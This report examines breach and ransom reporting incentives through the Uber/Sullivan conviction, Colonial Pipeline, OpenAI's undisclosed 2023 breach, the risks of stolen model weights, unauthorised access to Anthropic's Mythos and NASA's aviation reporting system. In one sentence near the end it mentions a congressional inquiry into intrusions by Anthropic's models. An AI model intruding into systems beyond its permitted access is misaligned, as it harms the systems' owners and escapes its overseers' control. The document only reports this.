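In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal agency's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing somebody else's serious crime. Suffering a breach or paying hackers is not a crime under either charge.

The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's open investigation. Prosecutors had to show that an agency proceeding was under way, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to influence or impede it. The jury could count withholding or concealing information as corrupt if he did it for an improper purpose.

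Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent when he had no personal duty to speak. The Ninth Circuit replied that Uber did have a duty, and that a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty is guilty too. The judges thought the jury could not realistically have found that Sullivan withheld the information without also finding that he made Uber withhold it. They did not decide whether an employee could obstruct an agency by silence alone if neither he nor his company had to report. They also rejected his argument that telling Kalanick was enough, because Uber had withheld the information from the FTC.

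For misprision, the government had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony, that Sullivan knew this, that he knew the crime carried more than a year in prison, and that he concealed it. The Ninth Circuit summarises the statute as punishing a person who conceals a felony "or" fails to report it, but the statute's text joins the two with "and", so knowing of a felony and saying nothing is not enough. The non-disclosure agreement was damaging because it disguised the crime.

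Sullivan's main defence was that the agreement had made the hack lawful. Entering a computer is a federal crime only if it is unauthorised, and Uber had agreed afterwards to treat the hackers as legitimate researchers. *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) describes the episode in a heading as an incident that Uber resolved through its bug-bounty programme. The judges held that authorisation depends on whether the hackers had permission when they entered. If companies could change an entry's legal status later, an honest researcher who had permission at the time could become a criminal. An extortionist could also steal data and demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom. The Justice Department warned of the same danger when it opposed a rehearing, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes appellate rehearing on conviction of former Uber security officer* (2025).

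Because of these limits, staying silent about a breach often breaks neither law. Suppose a thief copies Northlake's model weights. If no agency is investigating Northlake and no law requires a report, a security chief who tells nobody outside the company probably commits neither crime. If he pays the thief to sign a contract that describes the theft as research, he risks a misprision charge. If the FTC is already investigating Northlake's security and he approves a statement that nobody has copied the weights, he risks an obstruction charge too.

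Sullivan faced up to five years in prison for obstruction and three for misprision, but in 2023 the trial judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction on 13 March 2025, then issued an amended opinion and refused a rehearing on 12 November. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a jury must be told to look for a link, or "nexus", between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. He argued that other appeals courts require this link. The justices declined to hear the case on 29 June, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). The conviction stands, but declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

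### What the case may have taught security staff

The US government had never charged a corporate official over his handling of a hack until it prosecuted Uber's former security chief, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024). Such prosecutions could deter concealment in a way that fines do not, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, while a conviction falls on the person who made the decision. A security chief who would hide a breach to save his employer $10 million might not do so if he risked a criminal record.

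There is little evidence that the case has had this effect. Uber was more open about at least one later breach. On 9 October 2026 one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, told Uber that an intruder had used stolen login details to enter Uber's account with the supplier. Investigators confirmed by 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data, and Uber's letters to affected drivers are dated 10 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* (2026). The breach affected 150,000 drivers, according to *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026). But Uber had different managers by then. State laws also required notices and the supplier already knew about the breach, so Uber would have had trouble hiding it even if prosecutors had never charged Sullivan.

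Bitdefender's surveys do not show less pressure to stay quiet either, but even the 2023 survey came after the verdict, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Staff who were told to keep quiet may also have refused because they knew about the case.

The opposite worry is that security staff will avoid learning about crimes or writing down what they know. They have some reason to do so, because misprision requires full knowledge of the felony. Prosecutors could point to an email in which Sullivan told Khosrowshahi that the hackers were "unauthorized", and to a plea agreement he had signed as a prosecutor in an earlier hacking case, which stated a maximum sentence of five years. A manager who never asks whether an intruder copied anything leaves less evidence of this kind, but US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

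Schwarcz and colleagues found that many companies were already writing less down before the Sullivan verdict because their lawyers worried about legal privilege. The case may have reinforced the habit.

A written record can also protect an employee. An accurate memo from Sullivan to Uber's general counsel, saying that the FTC needed to know, would have been strong evidence in his favour. The case gives staff good reason not to lie to investigators or disguise a theft, but much less reason to volunteer a report, because outside an investigation they can usually avoid both crimes by doing nothing. A safe harbour could give them more reason to report.

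### Colonial's ransom and the FBI

On 7 May 2021, Colonial found that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its business computers. The group had entered through an old remote-access account that needed a password but no second proof of identity. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline because it didn't know whether the attackers could reach the equipment that controlled the fuel flow. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, gave this account under oath a month later to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, whose published record of the hearing is *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

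The company called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. The FBI brought in its DarkSide specialists from California and included CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in a call shortly after noon. That evening Blount decided to negotiate, and on 8 May the company paid through outside experts. Blount knew that the FBI advised against paying, though he didn't believe his staff had discussed the ransom with agents on the first day. He regarded the decision as the company's own. Colonial's emergency plan gave no guidance on ransoms.

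Blount was less open with the public about the payment. He told the senators he had kept it as confidential as possible because he was worried about security and wanted staff to concentrate on restarting the pipeline. A company can therefore report an attack promptly to government and still keep the ransom payment secret from almost everyone else.

On 7 June the government seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoin. Investigators followed the payment through bitcoin's public record of transactions to an address for which the FBI had the private key, roughly equivalent to a password. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* explains this method but not how the FBI obtained the key.

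The government had recovered about 85% of the coins but only 52% of their original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The 63.7 bitcoin it recovered were worth about $3.7 million when Colonial paid. The fall in price accounts for about $1.4 million of the $2.1 million shortfall, and the coins the government did not seize account for the other $0.7 million or so.

### What reporting did for Colonial

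Officials credited the recovery partly to Colonial's quick call, and Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, linked the two in her published remarks announcing it. The link is plausible because an early report lets investigators follow the money before criminals move it again or convert it into cash. But the seizure also depended on the FBI having the key, and the Department had an interest in advertising the benefits of reporting. Senator Rob Portman warned at the hearing that the Department would not be able to recover the ransom in other cases.

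Colonial also received practical help. Officials relaxed rules to let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. The White House arranged for Colonial to deal with most agencies through the Department of Energy, so its managers could give one briefing instead of many. Blount said this was extremely valuable when his staff were already overstretched, which suggests that an agency can make reporting less work by passing information to the others.

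Other companies benefited too. Colonial gave the FBI and CISA technical traces of the attack, including internet addresses, and CISA circulated them so that other operators could check their own networks. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told the Senate committee that he didn't think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not done so. Blount disagreed and said Colonial would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not promised to include the agency. Congress later passed a law on reporting such incidents to CISA.

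Reporting the attack could not restart the pipeline, which stayed shut until the following Wednesday. Paying the ransom did not restore the company's systems quickly either. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the criminals' key worked but was "not perfect". Colonial had good backups, but its experts needed days to work through them. A month after the attack, the company was only just bringing seven finance systems back into use.

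Colonial's openness did not bring it a safe harbour either. Senators questioned Blount about the unprotected account and how much the company spent on security. At a House hearing the next day, representatives also asked how open he had been with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet. In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed nearly $1 million in penalties. Most of its allegations concerned problems it had found before the attack, but it also said Colonial's poor planning for a manual restart had made the fuel shortage worse.

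Colonial is also weak evidence that companies will report when they have a choice. The shutdown left nearly 16,000 petrol stations without fuel, so the chance of discovery in the reporting formula was close to 100%, and the company had almost nothing to gain by hiding the attack. Uber's managers had more hope of keeping their breach secret because the hackers had copied data without disrupting the service.

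### Why companies pay

Colonial paid mainly to reduce downtime. Blount said he had not known how much of the network the attackers had damaged, so he wanted every means of restoring it. Suppose an attack costs Northlake $1 million a day, and it can restore its systems in ten days from backups or in six with the criminals' key. Paying a $2 million ransom would then avoid $4 million in losses. If the key saved only one day, Northlake would lose $1 million by paying. It has to decide whether to pay before it can test the key properly.

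A company with perfect backups may still pay because it fears that a gang will publish the data it stole. Uber's attackers had not encrypted its systems, so it paid only for secrecy and deletion. Paying for deletion is a poor bargain for a company whose model weights are stolen, because it cannot check whether the thief has deleted every copy. The thief could take Northlake's money and still sell the model to a competitor or a foreign government.

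Insurance can also make paying a ransom more attractive. Some policies reimburse ransoms as well as lost business, and insurers often provide the lawyers and negotiators. An insurer facing a $4 million claim for downtime will prefer to pay a $2 million ransom. The company gets its systems back sooner and may bear only a small part of the cost. Neither the insurer nor the company pays for the attacks that the ransom helps to finance.

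Companies also doubt that the police can help in time. The FBI seized Colonial's bitcoin almost four weeks after the pipeline restarted, so a promise of recovery would not have solved Blount's immediate problem. But investigators can sometimes help during an attack. From July 2022 the FBI had secret access to the systems of Hive, another ransomware gang. The FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack, as well as to earlier victims, and said this saved them $130 million in ransoms.

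The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. In the Sophos survey, 97% of ransomware victims said they had reported. The FBI's figure is a useful check on that survey because the FBI could count victims from inside the gang's own systems instead of asking companies whether they had reported. Hive was only one gang, and some victims may have told authorities abroad, so the true rate across all ransomware could be quite different.

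### Leniency for companies that pay and report

Paying a ransom can break sanctions law if the recipient is on a US government blacklist. Blount testified that Colonial's advisers had checked repeatedly that DarkSide was not on the list. Victims often cannot be sure whether they are paying a listed group, because gangs change their names and hide their members. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was paying a sanctioned group.

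In September 2021 the office published its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments*. The advisory strongly discourages payment and says the office will normally refuse requests for permission to pay a sanctioned group. But it treats a prompt, complete report of the attack to law enforcement or another relevant agency, such as CISA, as voluntary self-disclosure and a significant mitigating factor. Continued cooperation and good security before the attack also count in the company's favour. If a company has done these things, the office is more likely to close the case with a private letter than with a public penalty.

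Under the main sanctions law, the maximum civil penalty for a large payment is twice its value. If Northlake paid $2 million to a sanctioned gang, it could face a penalty of up to $4 million. In the most serious cases, the Treasury's general guidelines set the starting point at this maximum, or at half of it if the company disclosed the violation itself. Prompt reporting would reduce Northlake's starting point to $2 million, and cooperation could reduce the penalty further. In a less serious case, Northlake might receive only the private letter.

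This leniency encourages companies to report an attack early more than it encourages them to confess to a payment later. A company that calls the FBI before it pays can earn credit even if the gang later turns out to be under sanctions, but one that has already paid in secret may decide that a report would only expose the violation. The advisory also leaves the final decision to the Treasury and gives no protection against the FTC, the states or customers' lawsuits.

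Britain offers companies that pay ransoms less reassurance, but it separates reports from regulation more clearly. In July 2022 the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote to lawyers about ransom payments. They said the ICO would not treat payment as reducing the risk to people whose data had been stolen, so paying would not reduce a company's penalty. But the ICO would take into account whether the company had reported the attack and followed the NCSC's advice.

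The two bodies went further in a memorandum of understanding in September 2023. The ICO agreed to consider lower penalties for companies that reported to the NCSC and worked with it. The NCSC, which helps victims and cannot fine them, promised not to share a company's information with the ICO without the company's consent. A company can therefore get technical help without automatically giving evidence to the regulator, but it must still report many personal data breaches directly to the ICO, usually within 72 hours.

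Cooperation appears to have reduced one fine substantially. In 2024 the ICO proposed to fine Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £6.09 million over a ransomware attack. In 2025 it cut the fine by about half, to £3.07 million, citing the company's work with the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the health service. Advanced also agreed to settle the case, so the figures do not show how much of the reduction was for cooperation, and a company in the middle of an attack cannot rely on a fixed discount.

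### Britain's plans to restrict ransom payments

The British government also wants to stop some victims from paying. In January 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and by owners and operators of regulated critical infrastructure. The ban would cover the National Health Service, local councils and schools, according to the technology journalist Dan Raywood. Other businesses would have to tell the government if they intended to pay. A separate measure would require victims to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours.

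The UK government received 273 responses and published its reply on 22 July 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Most respondents supported the targeted ban. The payment ban and the duty to report an intended payment were still proposals in February 2026, when Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) described them. By then, Australia already required some businesses to report ransoms they had paid.

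A ban on ransom payments would reduce the incentive to attack hospitals and power companies if criminals believed it would hold. It would also leave an operator in Colonial's position with fewer ways to restore an essential service. An operator that paid anyway would have to admit breaking the law to report the payment, so a ban could push the most desperate victims to hide their payments, as Uber did.

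The duty to notify the government before paying avoids part of this problem. A business outside the ban would contact officials while payment was still legal, and the officials could warn it about sanctions or offer a decryption key if they had one. If Uber had faced such a duty in 2016, its managers would have had to tell the government about the hackers before paying them $100,000. The managers might still have called the payment a bug bounty, so the rule would need to define a ransom by what the company was paying for.

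## The OpenAI breach of 2023 that was not reported

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and stole details about the design of its AI technology. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Unlike Uber, it had lost no customer data, so ordinary breach laws gave it no clear duty to report.

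The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources, in a story that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

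The public learned of the breach about 15 months after OpenAI's employees did. The executives had not hidden it very carefully, since anyone at the meeting could have told a journalist or the FBI. It still stayed out of the news all that time, which suggests that a developer's chance of being found out can be low even when many people know.

### OpenAI's reasons and an employee's criticism

The two people told the Times that executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought national security was not at risk, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to any foreign state.

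The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual was a weak reason for not calling the FBI, which was better placed to check it. A company can usually see which account an intruder used and where the connection seemed to come from. Investigators can compare those traces with other attacks and with intelligence that the company cannot see. The Times reported no evidence that the executives were wrong, but even a private individual can sell what he steals to a government.

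OpenAI's decision not to report the breach looked more reasonable at the time than it would now. The hacker had taken employees' discussions, not a model, and many people in the industry doubted that even a stolen model would do much damage. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that Anthropic's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands.

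Leopold Aschenbrenner managed technical programmes at OpenAI intended to keep future AI from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later described its security as "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key research secrets, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

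OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said its human resources department had formally warned him after he took his concerns to the board, and that the company had told him those concerns were a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The company also said it had told the board about the breach before Aschenbrenner joined, according to CryptoSlate. If so, his memo complained about OpenAI's security in general and did not expose a breach that executives had kept from the board.

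Public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed him. But other employees could see that a colleague who had criticised the company's security to the board had lost his job, and some may have become less willing to raise such concerns. This matters for reporting because employees may be the only people who can tell the government about a breach that their company has not disclosed.

### Why breach laws miss stolen weights

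State breach laws cover only personal information, so a developer may have to disclose a small loss but not a much larger one. Suppose a thief steals the weights of a model that cost $1 billion to train, along with a payroll spreadsheet containing the names and Social Security numbers of 300 employees. The developer would have to notify the employees about the spreadsheet but would not have to mention the weights. If the thief had taken only the weights, the developer would not have to notify anyone.

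Other laws leave much the same gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day rule applies to public companies, and OpenAI was privately held in 2023. Trade-secret law allows a company to sue a thief and prosecutors to charge him, but it doesn't require the victim to report the theft. A contract might require a developer to tell a business partner about a breach, but the partner could also keep it secret. Even the newer AI laws of California and New York count unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to a summary in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

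Research secrets like those stolen from OpenAI fit these laws even less well. A thief who reads engineers' discussions may learn a training method that a rival could use in its own models for years, whereas one who copies weights gets a finished model. The developer may not know exactly what the thief learned or what it was worth, and it cannot undo the loss the way it can change a stolen password.

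### A theft that customers may not notice

When someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has the original file. Its chatbot works as before, so customers have no reason to suspect a theft. Colonial Pipeline could not have hidden the attack on it for long because petrol stations ran dry, but a developer that discovers a theft may be the only party besides the thief that knows about it.

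People other than the developer may suffer most of the harm from stolen weights. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which describes a Financial Times report, explains that someone with stolen weights could get many of a model's abilities without paying the billions of dollars that training can cost, and could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A criminal group might use it to attack hospitals, or a foreign government might use it for espionage. A prompt report would mainly help these potential victims, so the developer has little commercial reason to make one.

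The same article says security assessors rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but is vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and neither company has published the assessments. If the ratings are right, the companies are least protected against the intruders who are best at avoiding detection, and may not know about some thefts they would have reported.

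Since 2023, models have also become much more dangerous in the wrong hands. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it would not release publicly because it was so good at hacking. If a model like that were stolen, believing that the thief was a private individual would be little comfort. Anthropic now says that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires government and industry to cooperate.

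### What an admission could cost

A developer that admits a theft may alarm investors, business partners and regulators. Investors value the developer largely for technology that its rivals lack, and the theft may have given that technology to a rival. Partners may worry about the data they have shared with the developer. Regulators and legislators may ask whether a company that failed to protect one model should train a stronger one.

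The theft of model weights damages an AI developer's main asset, and news of the theft can damage it further because other rivals learn that a copy exists. A retailer that loses customers' card numbers also faces angry investors and regulators, but it still has its shops and goods. Amir and colleagues found that share prices fell further when outsiders exposed a hidden attack than when companies disclosed one, but that matters less to managers who expect the attack to stay hidden.

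### Reasons to leave the decision to developers

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, even without a law requiring it. If a rival copied Northlake's $1 billion model by breaking into its systems, Northlake would lose much of the return on its investment, so it would spend heavily on security even if it never expected to report a breach.

But ProtoThema notes that stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could slow development while companies are racing to build more powerful systems. A developer may accept some risk of theft to stay ahead, especially if much of the harm would fall on others. Wanting to prevent theft also does not give a developer a reason to tell anyone after it happens.

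Early publicity can also help an attacker by revealing a weakness before engineers have fixed it, or by prompting an intruder to destroy evidence while investigators are still watching him. These are good reasons to delay a public announcement, but much weaker reasons not to tell the FBI in confidence, provided the FBI can keep the report secret.

OpenAI handled these risks openly after another intrusion in May 2026. On 11 May, hackers slipped malicious code into packages from TanStack, a set of free tools that many software developers use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI described the effects two days later in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attack had infected two employees' devices, and the hackers had stolen some login credentials from the company's internal code repositories. Those repositories also held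 the digital certificates that computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI.

Publicity could have encouraged someone to use those certificates to disguise malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had already worked to block Apple's approval of any new Mac software signed with them, and it gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It also admitted that the two devices had not yet received new security settings that would have kept the malware out, an admission that plaintiffs could use in a lawsuit.

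OpenAI disclosed this incident much faster than the 2023 breach, but the circumstances were different. The wider attack was already public, and OpenAI needed its Mac users to act. The company said it had hired an outside forensics firm and was working with the companies that run the app platforms. It did not mention the police or any government agency, though it may have told them privately.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

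A month earlier, outsiders had gained access to the Anthropic model that was too good at hacking to release publicly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

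Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the problem extended further. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three people were involved, and Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April.

This was a breach, but nothing made public suggests that anyone copied the weights. The group could send requests to Mythos only while the connection stayed open, so Anthropic could end the access by closing it. Anthropic could not have shut off a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

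The public learned of the access from journalists, 14 days after it began. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report claiming unauthorised access", so the company may itself have learned of the problem from Bloomberg's questions, and the delay does not show that it hid the access. In that case a safe harbour would have made no difference during those two weeks, because Anthropic could not have reported something it had not noticed. Better monitoring of its vendors might have helped.

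It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told any government. No US agency responsible for cybersecurity or AI had commented by late April, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Anthropic Mythos Unauthorized Access* (2026), an article on a security-industry site. The California bulletin directs readers to the state's channel for reporting AI safety incidents, but it relies on Reuters for how the users got in. The agency may have received no report from Anthropic, or may have received one it had to keep confidential.

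### What developers promise to tell governments

The Future of Life Institute asked developers about their reporting commitments and searched their published policies for evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows its findings for the American and European companies. The last column is a judgment about a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Developer | Promise to tell governments | Clearly covers such a theft? |
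|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will report serious AI incidents and critical safety incidents by the legal deadlines | No, unless the law counts the theft as one of these |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body | No |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model reaches a capability level that poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety | No |
| Meta | Will share summaries, as appropriate, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | No |
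| xAI | None found | No |
| Mistral | None found | No |

Anthropic's commitment is the most detailed. Its compliance framework of February 2026 describes how staff should identify an incident, notify a designated commander and assemble a team of specialists. But the duty to report depends on California's AI law and the European Union's rules, so the framework adds little where those laws do not apply. Anthropic had earlier promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in its previous edition. Officials would then have learned that a model was dangerous, but not that someone had stolen it.

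The promises from Google DeepMind and Meta also mainly concern what their models can do. Phrases such as "aim to" and "as appropriate" allow both companies to decide not to report. Their lawyers may prefer this wording because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. OpenAI can report a theft without a written requirement, but its staff have no published rule to point to if executives decide to stay silent, as they did in 2023.

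The three Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, must report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by their users to the Chinese authorities. Those duties are mainly about controlling information and do not obviously cover stolen weights. Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that it had contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour procedure for reaching them about particular risks.

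Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have made a clearer commitment to one another by signing an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, so a rival could hear about an attempted theft that no government agency knows about. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared information under the agreement, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had described.

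Companies may have stricter internal rules than the ones they publish, but outsiders have had trouble finding out. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Anthropic when its internal protocols required it to report incidents to government. He was investigating intrusions by Anthropic's models, but the answer could also have shown what Anthropic would do after a theft. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered.

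## The aviation reporting system that waives penalties

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots and others in US aviation report mistakes and hazards to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, does not learn who filed a report and waives some penalties for people who file reports. The system grew out of a 1974 crash in which an airliner hit a mountain that another airline's crew had narrowly missed six weeks earlier.

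### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. When it was 44 miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, though his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart and keep clear of high ground themselves. The plane hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

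The earlier crew, from United Airlines, had misunderstood the same approach in the same way but landed safely. They reported this to the airline under a programme, begun that January, that accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish pilots. United raised the incident with FAA staff at Dulles and warned its own pilots, but saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything. There was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and recommended that the FAA offer immunity to pilots and controllers who reported such conditions.

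Fear of punishment only partly explains the crash, because TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion as a contributing factor. Immunity can bring in more warnings without ensuring that a regulator acts on them.

### Why the FAA handed its scheme to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting scheme in spring 1975. It promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but few people used the scheme. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes this partly to distrust. Pilots and others who had helped the FAA study near misses believed that it had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971 and revoked the scheme's immunity after about a year. Reports then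 fell so sharply that the agency abandoned it.

The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had researchers studying human error in aviation and no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after they got the plan changed so that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models. NASA began work in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its early results. Eisenbraun says the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over.

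He treats this as evidence that immunity works, but the FAA had already offered immunity in 1975, so the change of recipient probably mattered more. Reporting to NASA was safer because the FAA would not receive the pilot's name, whereas a pilot who reported to the FAA had to trust it to keep its promise even if its leaders changed. This is the main argument for sending reports to a body without enforcement powers. The comparison is imperfect because the pilots' organisations also began to support reporting at about the same time.

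### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, online or by post. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most of the others came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA without removing the reporter's name. NASA also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the NTSB.

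For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It removes identifying details from the account and later destroys the original. Analysts select some of the anonymous accounts for a public database. These make up about 7% of all reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

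When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an anonymous alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it, such as an airport or the FAA, but it cannot order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake the pavement for an area in use.

Eisenbraun describes an earlier case that resembled the TWA crash. A pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet and followed a controller's directions over high ground. He had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which then changed its procedures there.

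### When the FAA waives the penalty

ASRS combines a use limitation with a waiver of penalties. The use limitation bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Because this covers derived information, investigators cannot use a report even as a lead.

The waiver applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. The current rules, in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), set four conditions:

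- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A person who meets all four conditions pays no fine and keeps their licence, but the FAA can still formally find that they broke the rules. Suppose a pilot descends too early by mistake and reports it to NASA three days later. A controller separately tells the FAA, which investigates and finds a violation. The pilot produces the dated strip and avoids a penalty. If she makes and reports a similar mistake two years later, and the FAA again learns of it from someone else, the earlier finding disqualifies her from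 the waiver. The FAA could suspend her licence, though it still could not use her second report against her.

The original waiver was broader, because one report protected everyone involved. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish it. He said it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. But John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the halted actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report.

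Bond and the system's advisory committee compromised. Only the person who filed a report would receive the waiver, and the FAA would continue its investigation even when the waiver applied. Pilots' and controllers' groups had feared that people would stop reporting if they lost immunity, but NASA went from receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change to 106,087 in 2023. More flying and easier online filing may explain some of the growth, but the figures suggest that a reporting system can succeed without protecting everyone from every penalty.

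### What 50 years of reports can show

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Many people evidently trust the system enough to use it, and their reports can lead to repairs, as in Las Vegas. NASA says ASRS also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential crew activity during critical parts of a flight.

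The reports cannot measure how often a hazard occurs. The FAA warns that most of them are unverified and that people report only some incidents. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) adds that the people who report are not a representative sample. Suppose pilots misread a runway sign 1,000 times in one year and report 20% of the cases, then misread it 800 times the next year and report 30%. NASA would receive 200 reports the first year and 240 the second, a rise of 20%, even though the mistake had become 20% less common.

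This makes a year with many reports hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes NASA's favourable view of the reports it received in 2023. More reports may well mean people have become more willing to speak up, but they could also mean flying has become more dangerous or more common. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

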